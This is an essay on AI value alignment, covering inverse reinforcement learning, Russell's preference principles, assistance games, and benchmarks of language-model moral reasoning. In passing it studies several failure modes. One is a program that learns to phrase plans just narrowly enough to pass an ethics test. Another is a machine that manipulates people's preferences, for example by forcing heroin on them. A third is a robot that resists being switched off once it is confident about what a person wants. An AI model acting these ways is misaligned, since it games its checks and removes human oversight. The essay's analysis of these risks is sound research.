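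Kim and colleagues call a method *mimetic* if it imitates what people do or say, and *anchored* if it ties the machine's conduct to something valuable in itself, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while one anchored to honesty would be honest except in a few recognised cases.

They also doubt that unbiased people are easy to find. Psychologists use the term *bounded ethicality* for unconscious influences that lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. People favour their own group, overlook misconduct when doing so benefits them, and tend to forget moral rules after cheating. In 2018, Amazon abandoned a tool for screening job applicants because the data it learned from came mostly from men. Professional ethicists are not a safe source either, since experiments have found that irrelevant factors sway their judgements about as much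 as other people's.

This evidence is less damaging to IRL than it looks. If people act against their moral beliefs, a program could learn from the beliefs as well as the actions. For example, it could compare what managers say about fair hiring with whom they hire, and treat the difference as bias. Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning cannot produce the principles for judging its own training data without circular reasoning. This claim seems too strong, because people correct some of their habits by appealing to other things they believe, and a program could do something similar.

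But the program would need the premise that considered beliefs count for more than habits, and sometimes the beliefs are worse than the habits. In 1838, after long debate, delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A program that learned from the delegates' considered opinions would have learned that the exclusion was right.

The logical point therefore holds even without bias. A program that observed only people who always acted well would learn what those people do, but someone would still have to know that their actions were good.

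### Testing a plan against a principle

In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour in which moral philosophy supplies the principles and machine learning supplies only facts. Their method starts with an *action plan*, which is an action together with the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. A man sees watches on open display in a shop. He would like to have one ($C_1$) and he can get away with taking it ($C_2$), so he will steal it ($A$):

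$$\big(C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a)\big) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

The arrow means that the agent a regards the reasons on the left as justifying the action on the right.

The next step is to choose a principle. The *generalisation principle*, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, rests on the idea that whether a reason justifies an action does not depend on who has the reason. If wanting a watch and being able to get away with theft justify stealing for one man, they justify it for everyone in his position. He must therefore be able to believe rationally that his reasons would still hold if everyone who had them stole.

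Applied to the theft, the principle yields a *test proposition*:

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\big(C_1(x) \wedge C_2(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

P means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the thief can rationally believe that everyone with his reasons steals and he can still get away with it.

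The remaining question, whether shops would tighten their security if theft became general, is factual, and Kim and colleagues suggest putting it to shop owners. If the owners say yes, the thief could no longer get away with stealing once everyone did it, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. The ShopWorld plan fails in the same way. The shopper steals because the chance of capture is below 30 per cent, and if everyone did so, shops would probably raise that chance.

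The test also works on less obvious cases. An ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip, even to fetch lunch, because it gets her there sooner. If every ambulance driver did this, motorists would learn to ignore sirens, and hers would no longer get her there sooner.

Kim and colleagues add a principle of utility and a principle of respect for other people's autonomy. Popular opinion can be relevant to both principles, but it doesn't determine what either one requires. In some countries, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Where nobody expects it, the same manoeuvre causes accidents. A machine has to know the local custom to work out the harm, but the custom is only one of the facts it must take into account.

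IRL could help answer the factual questions, for example by predicting how shop owners would react. But the generalisation test concerns a world in which everyone steals, and reward functions that fit shop owners' present behaviour equally well may predict different reactions in that world. Asking the owners may be more reliable.

A larger difficulty is that the test forbids some harmless plans. Ana plays tennis at seven on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty court came at seven, the courts would be full, so her plan fails the test. It passes if she restates her reason as "I play whenever I find a court empty", which everyone could do.

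But a thief can restate his reasons more narrowly too. He might plan to steal only from large chains when the alarm is broken and the guard is at lunch. Those conditions coincide so rarely that shops might not react even if everyone in his position stole. Kim and colleagues require a plan to state the most general reasons that the agent really takes as justifying the action, which is a fair answer when the agent is a person with real reasons. But a machine has whatever plans its designers write or its training produces, and a program rewarded for passing the test could learn to produce plans with reasons just narrow enough to pass.

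### Serving people instead of copying them

Stuart Russell, who first posed the problem of IRL, argues that a machine should not adopt the desires it infers. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he considers a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot should learn that its owner wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Its objective should be to satisfy the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be.

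The same reply applies to bad behaviour. In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell admitted that he behaves badly himself and said that a robot would not have to copy him. It might even help him resist temptation. If a robot understands that somebody steals to send their children to school, it can help with the schooling rather than steal.

This reply contains a moral premise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states it as the first of Russell's three principles, that a machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. The other two are that the machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

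The first principle logically closes the is-ought gap. Kim and colleagues describe a similar system as a hybrid of anchored and mimetic methods. Its designers treated people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars as votes and chose whichever option maximised overall utility. Kim and colleagues question the premise that the option with the most points is right, but accept that the argument is valid. So the gap does not refute Russell, though his conclusion still depends on his premise being true.

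In ShopWorld, a machine that serves only the shopper will still steal, though now on her behalf. Russell recognizes this problem, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of it in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her assistant might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws against such tricks would have loopholes that a very capable machine could find. Russell therefore wants machines to take everyone's preferences into account, including the shopkeeper's.

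Suppose the shopkeeper paid 20 dollars for the trinket, and a dollar is worth 1 point to everybody:

| | Shopper | Shopkeeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper buys | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 |
| Shopper steals | 60 − 100p | −20 | 40 − 100p |

Buying is better as long as there is any chance of capture, but only because the thief would be punished. The shopkeeper's loss of 30 dollars is canceled by the shopper's gain, so if the shop could never catch her, the two options would be equally good. If she were so poor that 30 dollars was worth 45 points to her, buying would total 25 points and an undetected theft 40, so the machine should steal.

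A defender of Russell can point out that the table leaves out many of the harms of theft. Shopkeepers hate being robbed, other customers pay for theft through higher prices, and people feel less safe where theft is common. In most real shops these harms would probably outweigh the benefits of stealing, and many utilitarians would say that they are what makes stealing wrong. Others believe that a thief wrongs even a shopkeeper who never notices the loss and would hardly mind it. The sum of preferences can represent that belief only as one more preference that some people have.

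### Whose preferences count, and for how much

Russell's principle refers to human preferences. In the comments on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of his book, one reader objects that this assumes a controversial moral view and asks why the preferences of animals shouldn't count. Many people care about animals, so a machine that served people would protect animals to some extent, but only as far as people cared, and most people buy the products of factory farms. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, another reader's account of the book, Russell argues that following widely shared but mistaken preferences is better than letting one programmer impose ideals on everyone, and that the machine's behaviour will improve as people's views do.

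The next choice is how to combine the preferences. Slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If people agree about how likely future events are, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises a weighted sum of their utilities:

$$W = \sum_i w_i U_i$$

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be, and we cannot infer them from behaviour, because behaviour does not show whose wishes are stronger. Giving everyone equal weight on some common scale is a moral decision, though an attractive one.

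The slides also cite a result by Critch, Russell and Desai for people who disagree about the future. Suppose two sisters share a robot that runs their farm, and one expects a drought while the other expects rain. Both could agree that the robot should give more weight to whoever turns out to be right, since each expects to be that person. The sister who was wrong then has less say in later years. This is efficient by the standards they both accepted in advance, but it may seem unfair to her when it happens.

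Giving everyone equal weight also has awkward consequences. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who benefits so much more from resources than other people do that total utility is highest when the monster has them all. In Russell's more practical "Somalia problem", a household robot that gave everyone's needs equal weight would leave to help people in much greater need, so nobody would buy one.

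Some people want others to suffer. If 1,000 people would each gain 1 point from watching a man's humiliation, and he would lose 900 points, the total is higher if he is humiliated. One proposal in the slides is to "zero out" such preferences, including sadism, pride and envy. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, a person with a negative altruism level gains from others' losses. To zero these out, the designer would replace every negative level with 0.

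Deleting sadistic preferences is sensible, but envy is harder to identify from people's choices. Suppose Nadia would give up 10 pounds to stop her manager's nephew from getting a bonus of 50 pounds that he did nothing to earn. She may resent his good luck, or she may object to favouritism. Her choice is the same either way, so a designer who deletes the preference as envy may be deleting a sense of justice.

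In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's view that a victim's right to life always trumps a deeply held religious belief that requires killing them. Few people would disagree. But a weighted sum of people's preferences doesn't guarantee this result, because enough believers with strong enough beliefs could outweigh one victim. Russell has added a right that limits what the sum can justify.

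He has also considered a more general filter for evil preferences, based on Kant. He suggests that a reward function that puts little or no value on other people's well-being is inconsistent, in the sense that nobody would get much reward if everyone had it. This is close to the generalisation principle that Kim and colleagues apply to the watch thief. The two sides are therefore closer than their arguments suggest. Both combine a moral principle with facts about people, and they disagree mainly about how much the principle should decide.

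People's preferences also change, partly because of what happens to them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person as they are that year or as they will be in 2035. He warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses this problem to object to the whole approach, arguing that if the only standard is satisfying preferences, we cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. For example, the shopper's assistant could satisfy her preferences perfectly by persuading her that she never liked trinkets.

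### Principles can be wrong too

A defender of IRL can also object that people choose moral principles with the same fallible minds that produce their behaviour, so a machine anchored to moral principles may be anchored to bad ones. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replied that their principles come from a logical analysis of action and don't rely on moral intuitions. In 2021, they said more modestly that they were not trying to defend the particular principles they chose.

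The modest version is easier to believe. One description of an always-honest machine has a footnote that allows it to lie to a madman with a gun who asks where your spouse is. Most people are certain that lying is right in this case and adjust the principle to fit, and hardly anyone reaches the exception by logic alone.

Their argument for autonomy has a similar weakness. They say that anyone who interferes with another person's plans for certain reasons must accept that others could interfere with his for the same reasons. Accepting this, they say, amounts to deciding not to do what he has decided to do. But a chess player can agree that her opponent has every reason to wreck her plans and still try to stop him. A ruthless businessman could think about his rivals the same way without contradicting himself.

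Russell has another reason to prefer learning over written principles. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes, Russell argues that nobody should put fixed values into a machine, because getting people's values exactly right is very difficult and getting them wrong is very dangerous. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer and to treat those predictions as uncertain. This is a good argument against installing a single principle with complete confidence, but a machine could also be uncertain about principles. Russell's first principle is fixed, and his machines are uncertain only about what people prefer.

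### What a machine could be aligned with

"Human values" can refer to several targets. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely distinguishing between them, and draws on the six that the philosopher Iason Gabriel identified in 2020. Suppose the shopper tells her assistant, "Get me that trinket, and spend as little as you can."

| Target | What the assistant might do |
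|---|---|
| Instructions | Steal it, since that costs nothing |
| Intentions | Look for an honest bargain, which is what she meant |
| Revealed preferences | Steal it if the risk is low, as she does herself |
| Informed preferences | Buy it if she has underestimated the risk, and otherwise steal it |
| Interests | Leave it on the shelf, because she is in debt |
| Values | Refuse to steal it, whatever she wants |

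IRL tries to learn the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, and a better model of behaviour can bring it closer to the preferences they would have if they were well informed. Gabriel argues that neither kind of preference is enough to determine what is right. People want things that harm themselves or others, and people deprived all their lives may have learned to want little. Even a well-informed person can be cruel. A person's interests are not a sufficient guide either, because stealing may be in the thief's interest.

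Several recent papers agree that preferences are the wrong target. Smart and colleagues trace the use of preferences in chatbot training to the economic theory of revealed preference, and note that developers treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that observed choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and that separating them requires moral concepts from outside preference theory. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that current training treats a rater's deep moral commitment the same as a superficial taste.

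The ratings have a partial defence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that a rater who compares two answers is judging which one better meets some standard, such as being a good answer for an assistant to give. A rater who sometimes shoplifts may still mark down an answer that explains how to do it, so her ratings are better moral evidence than her behaviour in shops. But a program trained on such ratings learns which standards the raters apply, and concluding that those standards are right requires a further premise. The ratings also stay fixed after the developer collects them, while people's standards may change.

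Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether adding up preferences is the right way to combine them. Suppose a plan would give nine people 2 points each and take 10 from a tenth. A machine that maximised the sum would go ahead, because the total is +8, but one that gave all the weight to whoever objected most strongly would not. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they warn against confusing any such rule with the standard of what is right. People might accept a rule as a workable way to settle disputes, as they accept a vote, and still think it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

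The workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum instead. It argues that AI should aim to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to people's differing values only above that minimum. The assistant in the shop would then never steal. But laws can be unjust, and a lawful assistant helping officials run elections in Pennsylvania after 1838 would have turned Black men away. If its designers had allowed it to ignore unjust laws, they would have needed some way to decide which laws were unjust.

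Gabriel concludes that machines should follow moral principles that leave room for people's wishes. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, he would look for principles they can accept as fair despite their disagreements. He doesn't think designers should try to find the true moral theory and install it, because building one group's theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else. One source of fair principles is the common ground between different traditions, such as support for basic human rights. Another is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either the shopper or the shopkeeper would probably forbid assistants to steal. A third source is democratic discussion and voting.

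Relying on a fair procedure does not derive an "ought" from an "is" either, because it assumes that people are free and equal and that fair procedures deserve respect. But people with different moral theories can share those assumptions more easily than they could share any complete theory. The assumptions also rule out some decisions. The Pennsylvania convention had no Black delegates, so its vote would not have counted under a procedure that had to include everyone willing to cooperate. The same requirement protects animals and people not yet born less well, because they are affected by what machines do but cannot take part in any discussion or vote.

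## Learning how people want to deliberate

Nora's mother has dementia and can no longer live alone. Nora has to choose between finding her a place in a care home and giving up work to look after her. An IRL program that had observed thousands of families might predict what Nora will do, but she isn't asking for a prediction. Before she decides, she wants to talk to her brother, visit some homes and think about what her mother would have said ten years ago. These are also preferences, but about how to decide rather than what to choose. A machine could learn them and either help her deliberate in that way or deliberate that way for her.

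The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this idea in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). As Christiano understood it, Stuart Russell thought that people have preferences about how to do moral deliberation, and that a machine should learn to deliberate in a way they endorse and then do it, instead of directly learning their views on hard subjects such as population ethics. Christiano had discussed this with Russell only once and warned that he might have misunderstood him, but he found the view very reasonable.

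This answers the charge of reductivism better than adding more features to a reward function does. The reward function would only guide the choice of method, and the machine would reach its moral conclusions by weighing reasons. It could reach a conclusion that nobody had acted on before, for example if every family it observed had overlooked the same consideration. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* suggests that deliberation could define what a person values, so that an outcome would be valuable to the extent that she would judge it valuable after thinking about it at length.

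### Assistance games

A machine that learns how Nora wants to deliberate has to act while it is still unsure what she wants. The standard model for this is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which can depend on both their actions and depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value of θ. The best pair of policies earns the highest total discounted reward on average. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what the person wants and the person has a reason to show it, without the designer having to program either motive separately.

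Finding the best policies for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game can be converted into a partially observable MDP with a single decision-maker, the kind of model that Abel and colleagues used for their burning room. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so a kitchen with 100 states and five possible reward functions has 500 hidden states. The robot can act optimally if it knows the current state and the current probability of each value of θ, so it doesn't need to remember everything the person has done.

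In ordinary IRL, the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why this is a poor way to teach. A woman values a paperclip at θ points and a staple at 1 − θ. A robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

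Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her. If she made one of each instead, she would get 1 point, which is 0.02 less. But the robot would infer that she valued both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 points to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

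More generally, making two staples brings her 92(1 − θ) points in total and making one of each brings her 51, so she should make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. In another experiment, simulated teachers guided a robot around a grid under 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from teachers who chose informative routes than from those who collected as much reward as possible. In one case, the reward-seeking teacher went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the informative one visited both good areas.

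Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot that doesn't expect to be taught can even leave a person with no way to get what she wants. She and the robot take turns to add blocks to a stack of two. She wants either a low shape, for which the next block must go at the side, or a tall one, for which it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts out 25 per cent sure that she wants the low shape, and she puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder would always do this for the low shape and half the time for the tall one, so the robot's new estimate is

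$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it builds that. Putting a block on top would have strengthened this mistaken belief. A robot that expected her to teach would take a block at the side as a sign that she wants the low shape. If she had wanted the tall shape, she would have put the block on top, because only the tall shape allows that.

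### What researchers have built since

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. If it builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it works out the right height and removes the remaining extra blocks.

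Working with a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how the player behaves. Models that pursued the reward almost perfectly were poor predictors of what people did. Working alone, these models finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of five real players.

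Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied assistance games to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the user's effort in giving it. Suppose Nora asks for a shortlist of good care homes. The assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that she mainly wants one nearby and a 30 per cent chance that she mainly wants specialist nurses. The right list is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. She loses 1 point each time she answers a question or corrects a list.

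If Nora can't correct the shortlist, sending one immediately is worth 7 points on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct it, sending one immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the assistant should send its best guess. Acting on a best guess is sensible for a shortlist, but not for moving her mother, which Nora could not easily undo.

In tests on household tasks, with language models playing the users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, which is worrying if they are supposed to deliberate on someone's behalf.

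These systems help people who already know what they want. The players in Laidlaw and colleagues' study could see the house they were supposed to build as a transparent blueprint on the screen. Nora has no such blueprint for her decision, so in the model's terms, she doesn't know θ either.

### The heroin example

In his 2016 post, Armstrong called IRL and assistance games very good ideas but argued that their models of people were too vague. A machine that could influence behaviour might push people into confirming whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Even a machine that avoided this would have to settle questions that people have not settled, such as what to do when their words and actions conflict. He wrote that it would in effect have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means.

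The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor replied that an assistance game treats a person's reward function as a fixed fact, which the machine cannot change. In her example, a machine thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 points to that person if they like it and −5 if they don't, and going without is worth 0. Giving it to them is therefore worth

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1$$

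The machine refuses. It also expects to learn nothing more from giving them heroin, because Taylor's model assumes that people report their preference correctly 80 per cent of the time whether or not they have taken the drug.

If the person asks for heroin, the probability that they like it rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent, and giving it to them is worth about 2.3 points. So this model stops the machine from forcing heroin on people, but not from supplying it on request.

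Taylor acknowledged that her machine wrongly predicts that a person given heroin would probably still say they disliked it. In Armstrong's counterexample, the machine correctly predicts that people will take more heroin if it forces some on them and will refuse heroin if it doesn't. If it also assumes that people are perfectly rational, it can explain both behaviors by inferring that people like heroin once somebody has forced it on them. If it scores that outcome 5 and being left alone 0, it will force heroin on them.

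People's behaviour after a forced dose of heroin shows that they then prefer more heroin to none, but not that they prefer a forced dose to being left alone. Armstrong's example therefore shows an inference that a machine with a bad behavioural model could make but doesn't have to. The danger is still real, because the assumption of rationality doesn't rule that inference out.

Christiano argued that a machine of the usual design has no incentive to manipulate people's answers, because it treats their values as fixed before it acts and so can't expect to make those values easier to satisfy. He agreed that it would be very hard to build a good enough model of how people's behaviour reflects their values, and that a machine with a bad model would perform badly. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's main worry, because a machine's false beliefs can harm people just as much when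 it has no motive to manipulate them.

The same problem can arise with deliberation. Suppose a machine assumes that whatever Nora concludes after a long discussion is what she really values, and predicts that two hours of one-sided argument would persuade her to choose the cheapest home. It could infer that she values the cheapest home once it has argued for it. Most people can see that forcing heroin on someone corrupts their preferences, but it is harder to say when persuasion does.

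### Choosing a way to deliberate

To learn how Nora wants to deliberate, an analyst might look at her last 20 hard decisions. She rang her brother first in 15 cases and decided alone in five. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of ringing him is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. She may ring him because he notices things she misses, or because he always agrees with her. If he always agrees, she might be ashamed of the habit and not want a machine to copy it. The analyst needs a normative assumption to separate the ways of thinking Nora endorses from those she merely falls into, as with Bob's values and his addiction.

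The analyst could ask Nora which habits she endorses, but her answer would also depend on how she thought about the question. The analyst could then ask whether she endorses that way of thinking, and so on. People can often stop asking early because they agree about methods more than about conclusions. Hardly anyone wants to make an important decision while drunk, or without hearing from the people it affects. This agreement is the best argument for the proposal, but it doesn't cover every method. One person may want to pray about a decision and another to calculate its consequences, and each may think the other's method leads to mistakes.

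People can also endorse bad methods of deliberation. If a man wants to hear only from people who share his prejudices, a machine that satisfies this preference will help him stay prejudiced. Kim and colleagues' objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" applies here too, since observing that people endorse a method doesn't show that the method is good.

Others may not know how they want to deliberate. *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay on the more limited approach, points out that people in entirely new situations haven't yet developed criteria for judging them. Nora knows how she usually makes decisions, but she has never had to speak for someone who can no longer speak for herself. In the comments on Armstrong's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more troubling possibility, that most people think they know how to find out what their values are but are wrong.

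Another question is who should do the deliberating. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell describes a game in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. If the robot is unsure of its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational, it always lets her, but this is no longer guaranteed if she is even slightly irrational. A robot that becomes confident about what she wants, and knows that she makes mistakes, has a reason to take control away from her.

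By the same logic, a machine confident about what Nora would conclude could choose a home before she had finished thinking. It might choose the home she would have chosen, but she may want to decide for herself.

### When deliberation changes the answer

In the original assistance game, θ never changes. But after visiting three homes, Nora may care less about the furniture and more about whether the staff know the residents' names. This is consistent with a fixed θ if she has discovered what she cared about all along. But the visits may have given her a new concern, in which case the machine was trying to learn something that did not yet exist.

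*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) allows preferences to change from one round to the next. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. The guarantee is that, in the long run, the person and the machine earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

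The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no learning method can keep up if an adversary chooses each new preference in response to what the players have done. In one game with three possible preferences and only two signals for communicating them, the adversary makes the players lose the equivalent of at least one round in six, however long they play. This is a worst case, since people don't change their values to defeat an assistant. But a conversation about values is meant to let people change their views in response to what they hear, and the guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

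Even asking people what they prefer can change what they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. A machine that asked Nora to pick a favourite home early on, just to learn her tastes, might strengthen a preference she barely had.

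*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method based on the idea that people form preferences through reflection. A language model helps people clarify their values in conversation before it learns how they want an AI system to behave. This is closer to moral learning than inferring a reward from behaviour alone is. But the model's choice of questions could affect what people conclude.

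*Constructive Alignment* proposes that AI systems should influence people's preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, among other conditions. This would rule out forced heroin if people regretted it once they were sober, but it may not settle Nora's case. She may choose the care home if she talks to its residents first, or choose to stay at home with her mother if they look through old photographs first, and be equally glad of either decision. A machine that arranges her week might therefore determine which decision she makes and endorses.

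### Leaving moral philosophy to people

A more modest approach, narrow value learning, avoids many of these problems. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts it with the opposite extreme, in which a learner would understand Nora's preferences about the distant future well enough to pursue them after her death. A narrow learner would learn only the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment. It would find homes with vacancies and book her visits, and leave her to decide what she owes her mother.

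One commenter on Armstrong's post, who had worked a little on IRL, thought such algorithms were meant to learn short-term practical preferences, not the whole of human values. The commenter thought people would then do moral philosophy with AI help, as they would almost everything else, but admitted that nobody understood very well how people and machines could keep improving each other this way.

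Wei Dai doubted that moral philosophy would benefit as early as other work. Computers had helped most with activities that people understood mathematically, such as chess and finding proofs. Nobody can say exactly what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or how to recognise a correct answer. If technology advances much faster than moral understanding, people could gain enormous power before they know what to do with it. Christiano tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm for some time, and that researchers should treat them as a separate problem from controlling AI.

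The narrow approach is safer for now, because a wrongly booked appointment does little harm and Nora can correct it. But practical help can still influence her moral decision. If the assistant lists only care homes, Nora may never consider a live-in carer. A designer who wants to leave that decision to her still has to judge which options and facts she should see.

### Language models that reason about moral questions

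Wei Dai's doubt is easier to examine now that language models can discuss moral questions. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how they reason instead of which answer they give. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an analysis identifies everyone affected. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two groups received nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. This kind of test suits the idea of endorsed deliberation, because people who disagree about an answer can still agree that somebody reasoned well.

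*MoReBench* reported that leading models reasoned less well than their results in mathematics and coding would suggest. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed criteria while the models had written essays. They asked models to write lists too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists they covered:

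| Model | Score for its essays | Share of the philosophers' criteria in its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The models also raised many relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out. This is good evidence that a language model could remind Nora of something she had missed, but weaker evidence that it could weigh the considerations for her. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists almost as complete as those of the leading models but wrote much worse essays, so listing considerations may be the easy part of moral reasoning.

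Researchers can also train a model to follow a procedure. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) teach a model to criticise and revise its own drafts, as in Constitutional AI, but they change the list of principles from one training example to the next, so the model has to learn how to apply principles in general. They then gave five trained models new principles. In 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, an AI judge preferred these models' answers to those of models that had only received the principles as instructions.

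Nora could give such a model the principle "Consider what my mother would have wanted before her illness", and it could check its advice against that. She would be telling it how she wants to deliberate, so it would not have to infer this from her phone calls. But the model is trained to apply her principles, not to assess whether she should change them.

John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for deliberation in which principles can change too. A person compares her principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises either until they fit together. If Nora believes that nobody should enter a care home against their will, but also that a friend was right to move his violent father into one, she has to give up or qualify one of these beliefs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns this process into a learning method for language models and links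 it to greater accuracy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a version of reflective equilibrium in which preferences count as evidence but not as the final standard.

This comes much closer to what critics of IRL mean by deliberation. It still depends on a good starting point, because someone whose prejudices are perfectly consistent will find no contradiction that would make them revise their views.

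Training a model to deliberate in a particular way may also change it in unintended ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed with respect to 66 values. They then tried to predict these side effects from the similarity of the values' written descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.05, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. Predictions based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. Nora might approve every word of a description of how her assistant should deliberate and still not know which other values the training would change.
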